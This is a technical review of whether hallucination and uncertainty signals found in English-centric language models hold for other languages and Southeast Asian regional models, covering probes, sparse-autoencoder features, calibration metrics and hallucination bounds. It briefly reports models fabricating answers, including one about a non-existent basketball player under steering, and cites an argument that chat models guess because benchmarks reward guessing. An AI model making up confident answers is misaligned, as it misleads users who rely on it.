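# Do hallucination and uncertainty signals found in English-centric language models hold for other languages and regional models?

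## What the English-language findings claim and how regional models are made

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". Most experiments use a simpler rule and count any wrong answer as a hallucination.

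Researchers have found several signals that help separate a model's reliable answers from its made-up ones. Some are patterns inside the model, and others appear in the text it produces. Most of this work used English questions and models trained mainly on English text. The signals may not carry over to Bengali or Lao, or to a model that a team in Singapore has adapted for Southeast Asia.

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the capital of Irion County, Texas, in five languages. It correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but answered Harbor Beach in Bengali and Albemarle in Hindi. Nothing in the wording of the Bengali reply indicates that it is wrong. Over 2,500 questions about capitals, the model was right 86% of the time in English. Its accuracy in Bengali was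 57% lower in relative terms, or about 37%. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that the factual answers of newer models, including Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Qwen 3 and Llama 4, are still unstable across languages.

A detector trained on English questions to flag answers likely to be wrong could miss the Harbor Beach error for either of two reasons. The model may carry no usable sign of error when it works in Bengali, or it may carry one in a form that the detector misreads. A few thousand labelled Bengali answers would fix the second problem but not the first. For this reason, Datta and colleagues trained some detectors on the language they tested and others on English alone. Using a detector in a language for which it has seen no labelled examples is called zero-shot transfer.

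### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a model processes text, its tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. How finely it cuts the text varies by language. The tokenizer of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models cuts Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into roughly five times as many tokens as an earlier tokenizer designed for Southeast Asia does.

The model holds a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in a mid-sized model such as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2). Each layer updates the vector, partly by using information from earlier tokens. The model then uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When the text reads "The capital of Irion County is", the hidden state at "is" has to contain whatever the model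 has retrieved about Irion County, because the model uses that state to predict the next token.

Anyone with access to the model's weights can copy that vector out and study it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a hidden state whether the model's answer is right. To train one, a researcher has the model answer thousands of questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and saves a hidden state from each. The choice of layer and token matters a lot, as do the labelled examples, since the probe learns only from those. A sparse autoencoder needs no right-or-wrong labels. It is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a handful of active features out of many thousands, each ideally with a single meaning. The researcher then checks which inputs activate which features.

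### Five signals and what researchers claimed for them

- Internal features. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, reported features in Google's Gemma 2 models that switch on almost exclusively for names the model can recall facts about, and others that switch on for names it cannot.
- Probes. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, claimed that hidden states contain much more information about whether an answer is right than earlier work had extracted, concentrated at the tokens that spell out the answer itself.
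- Token probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, claimed that when large models choose among lettered options, the probability they give an option matches how often such options are correct.
- Agreement between samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, claimed that asking the same question several times and measuring how far the answers differ in meaning predicts errors better than the rival methods they tried.
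- Stated confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, claimed that chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 put more accurate confidence into words than their own answer probabilities provide, often halving the calibration error.

These findings have limits even in English. The probes of Orgad and colleagues carried over between tasks that call on similar skills, such as two kinds of factual question, but otherwise did no better than simple token probabilities. A detector that fails on a Bengali test may therefore be failing because the test is new, and a fair experiment has to rule that out. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that checking agreement between samples cannot catch a mistake the model makes every time. If the Llama model wrongly answers Harbor Beach in all ten samples, for example, this check will miss the error.

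Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and noted that such a predictor might learn how hard questions are in general rather than what the particular model knows. When they compared two models of similar ability with different training data, each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictor did reflect some self-knowledge. This concern is greater for regional models. A question about a district in Laos may be hard for nearly every model but easy for one trained on a lot of Lao text, and a detector of general difficulty would reject that model's correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, and much less whether the answer is true. If so, a detector that relies on those states would accept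 a firmly memorised falsehood.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so about 80% of answers given at 80% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scores are.

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. In the form given in *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), one sorts N answers into M bins by confidence and computes

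$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|b_m|}{N}\,\bigl|acc(b_m) - conf(b_m)\bigr|$$

where |b_m| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(b_m) is the share of them that are correct and conf(b_m) is their average confidence. Zero is perfect. The weighting by bin size keeps a bin with three answers in it from counting as much as a bin with three hundred.

Studies usually report discrimination as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

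ECE can worsen from one language to another solely because accuracy falls. Suppose a model gives 100 answers in English, each with 90% confidence, so that all 100 fall into the same bin. If 60 are right, ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. If the model answers the same questions in another language with the same confidence but gets only 30 right, ECE doubles to |0.30 − 0.90| = 0.60. AUROC is 0.5 in both languages because every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the confidence score is equally useless as a warning in both.

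In the opposite case, calibration is poor but discrimination is perfect. Suppose that in the second language the model had given its 30 right answers 92% confidence and its 70 wrong answers 88%. With bins ten points wide, ECE is 0.64, worse than before. Yet AUROC is now 1, and a cut-off at 90% would separate all the right answers from the wrong ones. A low ECE can also mislead. Tian and colleagues point out that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination, since a few hundred labelled answers in the new language are often enough to rescale the scores. Rescaling cannot improve discrimination if it keeps the scores in the same order.

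Models' confidence falls outside English, but by less than their accuracy. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compares 25 models on the same items in English and 13 other languages, and finds that accuracy falls by 3.5 percentage points on average and confidence by only 1.8. A developer who keeps a confidence threshold that lets through 5% errors in English lets through 10% in Tamil.

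Published figures with the same label are not always calculated the same way. Kadavath and colleagues calculate ECE using ten bins with equal numbers of answers in each, while Tian and colleagues describe theirs as an average of squared errors, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Tian and colleagues also report an "AUC" that is different from AUROC. It measures the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system withholds its least confident ones, averaged over how many it withholds. This measure depends heavily on the model's accuracy before any answers are withheld. In the example of 100 answers at 90%, it would drop from about 0.6 to about 0.3 even though the signal had not changed.

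### Three ways to build a regional model

A developer can train a regional model from scratch, starting with random weights, as was done with Jais, a 2023 model for Arabic and English. But this requires a lot of text. OLMo 2, an open English-only model, was trained on more than four trillion tokens, and few languages have anything close to that. Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *OPENSEAL*, cite evidence that adapting an existing model is cheaper and more effective than training from scratch.

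Developers therefore commonly use continued pretraining, in which they train a finished model further on next-word prediction, using text in the target languages. All the Southeast Asian models below were made this way. AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, built the SEA-LION family.

| Regional model | Starting model | Text added in continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3 | Llama 3.1 8B; Gemma 2 9B | 200 billion tokens each |
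| SEA-LION v4 | Gemma 3 27B; Qwen 3 32B | about 500 billion; about 100 billion |
| SEA-LION v4.8 | Nemotron 3 30B; Nemotron 3 120B | 150 billion; 33.5 billion |
| Sailor 2 | Qwen 2.5, enlarged | 500 billion |
| OpenSEAL | OLMo 2 7B | 34.7 billion |

Some of this text is English or computer code. After a series of small trials, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025, *SEA-LION*) trained SEA-LION v3 on 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% code, because a model trained only on new material tends to lose old skills. OpenSEAL was trained on sentence pairs, each in English and a regional language, with one block in four repeating material from OLMo 2's earlier training. The added text amounts to less than 1% of what OLMo 2 had already been trained on, and the computing cost was under $12,000. SeaLLM 3's developers changed only the small subset of weights that they had identified as specific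 to a language. A "regional" model can therefore be mostly the model it started from, which is one reason to think that signals found in the original might also be present in it.

The third route is instruction tuning alone. The developer skips continued pretraining and trains an existing model on questions paired with example answers in the target language. Teams that do continued pretraining nearly always add this step afterwards. SEA-LION v3 was tuned on 16.8 million such pairs: about 9.5 million mainly in English, on reasoning, mathematics and code, and then 7.3 million more, of which 5 million were in Southeast Asian languages. Those 5 million were generated by Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. The way a regional model expresses certainty or doubt may therefore come partly from the models that generated its training data.

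The training stages are also hard to separate. Ng and colleagues averaged the weights of their Llama version with those of the original Llama 3.1 chat model more than once, to restore abilities that training had weakened. For SEA-LION v4.8, a stronger "teacher" model scored the new model's own replies token by token. Comparing a released regional model with the model it was built from therefore measures the combined effect of all these steps. Isolating the effect of continued pretraining on a signal requires testing the checkpoint saved just after that stage.

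### Question language, subject matter and model training

When someone says that a hallucination signal "works in other languages", they may have changed any of three things.

The language of the question can change while the fact and the model stay fixed. In the Irion County test, for example, a question about an American fact was translated and put to the same Llama model. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Paths Not Taken* that multilingual models tend to retrieve a fact in English first and translate it in their later layers, so a signal measured before the translation might look much the same whatever language the user typed.

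The second difference is subject matter. A question about a Lao district or a Saudi artist concerns local knowledge, recorded mainly in the local language, so the model may have no English version of the fact to retrieve. The third is the model's training, which differs when the same Lao question goes to Gemma 2 and to the SEA-LION model made from it. Datta and colleagues tested only general-purpose Llama and Mistral models, so their experiments provide good evidence about question language but none about SEA-LION.

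The effects of language and subject matter are hard to separate because each depends on the other. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, found that some models correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but failed when asked in English. In their tests of 13 languages, Llama 3 70B got 2.4% of questions wrong when asked in the language of the country the question was about, and 9.9% wrong otherwise. English is therefore not always a model's best language, and a test made of translated American trivia may understate what a model knows in Arabic.

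When a user in Vientiane asks a Southeast Asian model, in Lao, about a nearby district, the language, the topic and the model's training all differ from the English-language case. If a detector built for English then misses a false answer, it is impossible to tell from that failure alone which difference caused it.

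## Why a model can know a fact in one language and get it wrong in another

In the Irion County example, the Llama model answered correctly in English and German, so its weights contained the fact even though it answered wrongly in Bengali. Researchers have traced how a model processes questions layer by layer to find where such facts get lost.

### From question to answer

Lu, Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with 28 layers. They collected 477 facts, such as Thailand's main religion being Buddhism, and worded each as an unfinished sentence in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, with the answer as the next word. They then used the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final prediction step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. It shows which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When all goes well, a Japanese question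 about Thailand's religion passes through four steps:

1. The early layers turn the Japanese wording into a representation close to that of the English question. This step is the least certain, because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers.
2. Around layer 16, the hidden state at the last token points to the English word "religion", the relation that the question asks about.
3. By layer 21, the English answer "Buddhism" has replaced "religion" as the top prediction.
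4. After layer 21, the Japanese word for Buddhism climbs the ranking and takes over in the last few layers.

The model completed only 21.3% of the sentences correctly. In 78.3% of the errors, the correct English answer never became the top prediction, which is a retrieval failure. In the other 21.7%, the English answer was the top prediction around layer 21, but the model did not go on to produce the correct word in the sentence's language, which is a conversion failure. Across all sentences, about 62% were retrieval failures and about 17% were conversion failures.

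When the team asked the model to translate the answer words, it got 56.1% of them right, so conversion failures do not come from a general inability to translate. The model used partly different neurons for translating words and for converting its answers to factual questions, though both took place in the same layers. The team computed the average difference between the model's hidden states on translation prompts and on factual prompts, and added it at layer 21 while the model answered factual questions. On test questions where the model had found the correct English answer, the share it converted correctly rose from 40% to 68%.

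A retrieval failure does not prove that the model lacks the fact either. The relation word ranked first at layer 16 for 43% of English prompts but only 33% of non-English prompts, so the model often failed to identify which relation a non-English question was about. Adding a second vector, taken from prompts with five worked examples, strengthened this step. The two vectors together raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by almost 38 points in the weakest language, so the model already held some of the facts it had failed to retrieve.

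These shares come from one small model and five non-English languages, all with plenty of text. The facts cover many regions, including one about the instrument the Japanese composer Joe Hisaishi plays. But English text also records facts of this kind, so the shares may differ for local knowledge.

In a conversion failure, the model retrieves the fact but still gives a wrong answer, so a hallucination detector that reads the middle layers could correctly detect the retrieval and miss the error. If the split in Llama 3.2 3B held elsewhere, even a perfect detector of retrieved knowledge would miss about one error in five outside English. Signals from the last layers or from the answer's own tokens have a better chance of catching these errors because they come after the conversion.

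A similar problem arises when the model recognises Thailand but not "religion". A feature that responds to familiar names would be active, but the answer could still be wrong. This can happen in English too, but the figures for layer 16 suggest it is more common in other languages.

### Recognising the name

A model has to identify the entity in a question before it can retrieve facts about it. Aggarwal and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B which country Dijon is in. It answered correctly in English, but in Hindi it read the name as "De Janeiro" and answered Brazil.

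*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models answer more consistently across two languages when they can translate the names in a fact between them. The paper used 2,619 facts from KLAR, a set of factual questions with parallel versions in 17 languages. For each pair of languages, it measured how often each of 12 models could translate the names from one to the other, which it calls entity alignment. It also measured consistency, the share of facts a model gets right in both languages out of those it gets right in at least one. Across the 136 language pairs, the correlation between consistency and alignment was above 0.7 in every model for the subject's name, and above 0.5 for the answer's name.

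This kind of correlation is hard to interpret because a model trained on little Hebrew will be bad at both translating Hebrew names and answering Hebrew questions. Liu and colleagues also report that over 99% of consistent facts in the Gemma and Qwen models are aligned. But they count a fact as aligned if the model can translate either its subject or its answer in either direction, and between 91% and 100% of all facts pass that test in the nine multilingual models. A high rate among consistent facts is therefore unsurprising. The facts that fail the test are more informative, because models got fewer than 10% of them right in both languages, compared with between 32% and 64% of all facts in the multilingual models.

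The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues added the English name in brackets after the original one, so that a Japanese question about France also contained the word "France". Average accuracy rose from 71% to 76% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 73% to 76% in Gemma 3 12B. It rose more in the English-centred OLMo 2 models, from 43% to 56% in the 13B model and from 38% to 47% in the 7B model. Unrecognised names thus cause a modest number of errors in large multilingual models and more in a model like OLMo 2 7B, the starting point for OpenSEAL.

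Because a model can fail at so many points, it rarely gets a fact right in every language. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 2,039 facts, using multiple-choice questions with four options in 12 languages. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 54.2% in nine languages with a lot of text, including English, and 42.3% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. OLMo 2 7B averaged 46.7% and 37.5%. Qwen got only 5.3% of the facts right in all 12 languages, and OLMo 1.7%. These last two figures make the problem look a little worse than it is, because one wrong answer in 12 disqualifies a fact. A model that was right 90% of the time in each language, with unrelated errors, would get only 28% of facts right in all of them.

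### How often the training text states a fact

Better access to stored facts cannot help with a fact the model never learned. In most cases, what a model learns depends on how often the fact appeared in its training text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied this in an early version of OLMo 7B, whose developers released the training text and many intermediate checkpoints. For each of 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the training documents that contain both the subject and the answer. The probability of recall rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of that count, with a correlation of 0.93 at the last checkpoint. An increase from 10 to 100 documents therefore raises the probability of recall by about the same amount as an increase from 100 to 1,000.

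The correlation was already strong after 125 billion tokens of training. English accuracy reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely improved over the rest of training, which continued to about 1.7 trillion. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off much earlier and was lower. Catalan, French and Spanish, which share the Latin alphabet with English, kept improving.

Frequency is much less useful for predicting whether the model will recall a particular fact. Liu and colleagues chose the best frequency cut-off for each language and predicted that the model would recall every fact above it. This rule was right 82% of the time in English, but the model recalls about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success would have done nearly as well. In Spanish and Catalan the rule was right only 60% and 63% of the time, partly because names such as "Paris" are spelled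 the same in several languages and the counts mix them together.

In each non-English language, the model also recalled between 134 and 384 facts that fell below the cut-off, compared with only 7 in English. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to cross-lingual transfer, in which the model learns a fact from English text and uses it in another language. As evidence, they found that a question's hidden states were closer to those of its English version when the model recalled the rare fact than when it got the fact wrong. Many of the recalled facts involve relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on, so the model probably guessed some of them. In languages with non-Latin scripts, transfer also helped with names of musical instruments and manufacturers. Transfer was limited in scale, and it cannot help with facts that English text does not contain.

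Local knowledge is at a particular disadvantage. Thousands of English documents mention Thailand's main religion, and a model can carry that fact over into Korean, but the name of a district official in Laos may appear only in a few Lao documents.

### A lower limit on made-up facts

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain conditions facts of this rare kind force a model to make things up. Suppose the training text consists of n documents, each stating at most one fact, and that none of them contains an error. The facts are arbitrary, so nobody could work out a missing one from the rest. What somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday is an example, while the sum of two numbers is not. Then, with at least 99% probability,

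$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; MF - Mis - \frac{300\,|F|}{|W|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by n. Mis measures the model's miscalibration, in a special sense explained below. |F| is the number of true facts and |W| the number of plausible false ones.

The argument starts from a statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. If 30% of the facts in a large sample appear only once, then about 30% of the next facts from the same source will be new. A model that imitates its training text well must therefore give about 30% of its probability to facts it has not seen. It has no way to separate true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that 30% goes to falsehoods. The proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, though a weaker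 version relaxes this assumption.

Two hypothetical collections of text illustrate the bound. Both record which official visited which village on which day, and for both, plausible false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one. The model trained on each collection is perfectly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense.

| | Large-language corpus | Small-language corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Documents (n) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
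| Facts that appear exactly once | 100,000 | 6,000 |
| MF | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 300 × true ÷ false facts | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 7 ÷ √n | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| Lowest possible hallucination rate | 9.3% | 53% |

The gap comes from how often the texts repeat facts. Corpus size affects the bound only through its last term. A third corpus of 10,000 documents that stated 500 facts 20 times each would have an MF of zero, and the bound would allow a model that never hallucinates. Text in small languages may well contain more facts that appear only once, but that has to be measured, because the theorem does not establish it.

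The theorem also treats a fact as the same fact regardless of its wording or language. A fact that appears once in Lao and a thousand times in English therefore counts as frequent, and a model that could transfer facts freely between languages would have no statistical reason to get it wrong in Lao. Real models transfer facts only partially. Local facts that have no English version would still count as rare under the theorem. Kalai and Vempala also give a version with a separate bound for each type of fact, so in principle one could calculate a bound for local facts alone.

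Kalai and Vempala's notion of calibration compares how often a model generates pieces of information, when it writes freely without a prompt, with how often such information occurs in real text. Expected calibration error (ECE) instead measures whether a model's confidence in its answers matches its chance of being right. Their notion also differs from calibration on single tokens. They point out that the simple models of past decades, which predicted each word from the two before it, were well calibrated on tokens but wrote mostly gibberish. So their theorem does not imply that a model with a low ECE in Bengali must hallucinate in Bengali, or that a model with a high ECE will not.

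*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that respond to prompts and can reply "I don't know". In its example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The 2024 formula could not have shown this because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so its third term would be 300/364, or 0.82, and would cancel the bound. The new version replaces that term with 2/364 but has a larger penalty for small training sets. The penalty is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.90 for ten thousand, so the guarantee is weakest where text is scarce.

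The result applies to base models, meaning models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues note that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it look answers up in a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that chat models keep guessing because developers compete on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

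### Asking in the region's own language

Llama 3 70B makes fewer errors on X-FaKT when a question is in the language of the country concerned. X-FaKT is a set of about 800 questions about which country a city, artist, festival or politician belongs to. Aggarwal and colleagues found the same advantage in all 14 models they tested. Gemma 2 9B got 5.0% of questions wrong in the country's own language and 22.3% in other languages. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B got 34.7% and 66.0% wrong.

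Averaged over all the models, the advantage for questions about a language's own country was about the same size in every group of languages. In English, Chinese, French and Japanese, the error rate was 3.8% for the language's own country and 29.8% for other countries. In Nepali, Ukrainian, Turkish, Swahili and Thai, the rates were 29.5% and 53.9%. So a Nepali speaker who asks about Nepal gets a wrong answer about as often as an English speaker who asks about a country other than the United States.

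A simpler explanation for at least some of this is that models tend to name a country associated with the language of the question. Every answer in X-FaKT is a country, so a model that replied "Nepal" to every question in Nepali would get all the questions about Nepal right and all the others wrong, without knowing any of the facts. A weaker tendency of this kind would produce the pattern that Aggarwal and colleagues found. Their other experiments suggest that models rely on such associations. When told that Li Wei lived in Russia and asked who lived in Russia, Mistral 7B replied that the name was Chinese and that Li Wei did not live there. Earlier work by Yin and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that English was often the best language for questions about other countries, including China.

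*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions with many kinds of answer. It tests six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to see whether working in another language brings out facts that the model fails to give in the question's language. One of its datasets, CLIKE (2025), contains facts about subjects that Wikipedia covers in all 13 languages tested. The table shows the results of several methods on CLIKE. For methods tested with more than one way of combining answers, it gives the best result.

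| Method | CLIKE questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Answer directly in the question's language | 54.6% |
| Reason first, in the question's language | 62.1% |
| 13 attempts in the question's language, combined | 64.0% |
| Translate into English, answer, translate back | 66.2% |
| Consider where the fact comes from, then choose a language | 70.4% |
| One attempt in each of 13 languages, combined | 72.3% |
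| 13 attempts, choosing a language each time, combined | 75.0% |

Extra thinking and extra attempts help even without a change of language, but changing the language adds more, and the gains vary a lot with the language of the question. For English questions, reasoning in English raised accuracy from 66.5% to 72.6%, and choosing a language raised it only to 75.5%. For Japanese questions, the same steps raised it from 39.3% to 52.6% and then to 66.8%. Japanese Wikipedia covers all of these subjects, so the low starting accuracy is unlikely to mean that the model had never read about them in Japanese.

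The same method also worked for facts tied to one language. The other dataset, ECLeKTic, covers 12 languages. Each question is about a subject that has a Wikipedia article in only one of them, and is asked in the others. Going through English improved accuracy by 9 points, and letting the model choose a language improved it by 15. Letting the model choose was also slightly more accurate than telling it which language the article was in (53.1% against 51.0%).

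The models could reach even more facts than these scores suggest. On CLIKE, at least one of the 13 languages produced the right answer for 86.3% of questions, 14 points more than the combined answer. That figure is generous because 13 attempts allow more lucky guesses than one, and 13 attempts in the question's own language already included a right answer 76.1% of the time. The ten-point difference is a better estimate of what changing the language contributes. On ECLeKTic, a method that gave weight to minority answers did slightly better than a majority vote. This suggests that the right answer to a local question sometimes appears in only a few languages, in which case agreement between languages is a poor guide to the truth.

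### Measured hallucination rates by language

All of this suggests models should hallucinate more in languages with less text. The two studies that have measured the rates directly disagree, partly because they measure different things.

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) examined long answers that six families of open models gave to open-ended questions in 30 languages. They trained a detector on machine translations of an English dataset and used it to mark words that the reference Wikipedia articles did not support. The models produced more hallucinated words in languages with a lot of text online, but only because their answers in those languages were longer. Relative to answer length, the number of hallucinated words seemed unrelated to how much online text a language has.

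This evidence is weaker for the smaller languages. Ul Islam and colleagues had people annotate test answers in five languages with plenty of text, and found that the estimated rates were similar to those from test answers written by a language model. They assumed the same similarity for the other 25 languages. A detector that missed more errors in some languages, such as those where machine translation is poor, could hide a real difference.

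Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found that hallucination rates differ clearly between languages. Their test, MultiWikiQHalluA, gives a model a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears word for word in the passage. A classifier then marks any part of the reply that the passage does not support. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported part.

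| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B (from Qwen) | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B (from Llama) | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The answer is in the passage, so a lack of stored knowledge cannot explain the Icelandic results. These errors come from reading the passage or writing the reply, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the same models would get a fact about Iceland wrong from memory.

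Part of the difference may also come from the measurement. Thoresen and Smart warn that their classifier may raise more false alarms in languages with less text, and that tokenizers split such languages into more pieces, which gives the classifier more chances to find an error. In Danish, the classifier was about 90% accurate on test data and flagged 7% or 8% of the tokens written by the four larger models, so its mistakes could account for much of what it flagged. In Icelandic it flagged between 15% and 20%, which is harder to explain that way, but they do not report its accuracy in Icelandic.

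The two studies agree that small models hallucinate more, although Thoresen and Smart found no steady improvement among the larger ones. Ul Islam and colleagues also found higher hallucination rates in models that support more languages. The model families they compared also differ in training data and tuning, so the result does not show that narrowing a given model's coverage would make it more truthful. It is therefore not a clear reason to prefer a regional model built for a handful of languages over a general one built for a hundred.

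## Internal features for known entities and answerable questions

After a language model reads a name such as "LeBron James", its internal features may indicate whether it can recall facts about that person. If so, a detector could raise a warning before the model starts to answer. Ferrando and colleagues found such features in Google's Gemma 2 models, using only English prompts.

They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and prompted the models for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled an entity as known to a model if it got at least two attributes right, labelled it unknown if it got every attribute wrong, and dropped the rest. The labels depend on what each model could recall, so even a famous film counts as unknown if the model gets all its attributes wrong. Some labels will be mistaken,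 since a model can guess a song's genre, or miss a city's elevation when it could correctly answer many other questions about the city.

Google had already trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Gemma 2. For each name, the team recorded which features were active at the name's last token, and gave each feature j a separation score:

$$s_j^{known} = f_j^{known} - f_j^{unknown}$$

Here f is the share of known or unknown names on which the feature is active. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Swapping the two terms gives the score for detecting unknown names.

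To find features that work across all four kinds of entity, such as songs and cities, the team scored each feature separately on each kind and chose the one whose lowest score was highest. They excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers, with scores levelling off around layer 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. One of them is active on real names such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and its counterpart is active on altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

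The features miss more cases than these examples suggest. The team tested them on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, nearly all of which should have been unknown to the models. The unknown feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. A detector that relied on the unknown feature alone would have missed almost half of these songs in the Gemma models.

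Across a large sample of web text, the features' activity had almost no correlation with token probabilities. This suggests that the features don't just measure how hard tokens are to predict, even though unfamiliar names are hard to predict. The distinction matters for other languages, where most text is harder for models to predict, but the sample was in English.

### Steering refusals with a feature

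To find out whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the hidden state x as the model processed a question:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d_j$$

The vector d_j is the feature's direction, and α sets how strongly it is added. With the unknown feature added, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known feature lowered refusals slightly, and the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. Editing the weights so that the model could no longer write in the unknown feature's direction cut refusals sharply.

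Steering has to be applied at the right strength. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin, though he was classed as an entity unknown to it. Moderate steering with the unknown feature produced a reply that it had no such information, while stronger steering produced text about a soccer player called Leo Barnhart. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known feature did not reduce refusals at all.

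Google trained the autoencoders on the base model, which had not had the chat training that rewards refusals. The same directions also controlled refusals in the chat model, so chat training seems to have reused an existing signal for this purpose. This gives some reason to hope that the signal also remains when a developer adapts a model to a region.

The features also affect recall through attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from one token to another. Early heads gather the pieces of a name into its last token. Later heads copy attributes, such as "Clippers" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, from that token to the end of the prompt. These later heads attend less to unknown names, and adding the unknown feature reduced their attention even to a known name. The evidence for this effect in Gemma 2 9B is mixed. The top unknown feature reduced attention significantly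 more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, though the second-best one did so in nine. If the mechanism also operates in other languages, a Lao spelling that fails to activate the known feature could stop the model from retrieving a fact it has stored.

The team also searched for features that predict errors, using only questions the chat model had agreed to answer. The best feature in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", so it seems to represent missing information in general. It predicts errors much less well than the steering results might suggest.

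### What the features need in order to work outside English

Spelling differences could make known-entity features less reliable in other languages. One extra letter in Michael Jordan's name was enough to make the model treat him as unknown, and foreign names often have several spellings in another script. Names in Khmer or Lao also break into more tokens, so the early attention heads have more pieces to combine. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites earlier work in which writing a non-Latin language in Latin letters activated a largely different set of features. Those features were associated with particular languages, so features for known names may be more stable.

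The autoencoders could be a bigger obstacle than the model. Those for Gemma 2 were trained mainly on English text, as Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. An autoencoder learns features that help it reconstruct its training data. If Gemma 2 marks Thai names as familiar along a direction that English text rarely activates, the autoencoder may have no feature for it, and a search of its features would miss the signal. A probe trained on Thai examples could still detect it.

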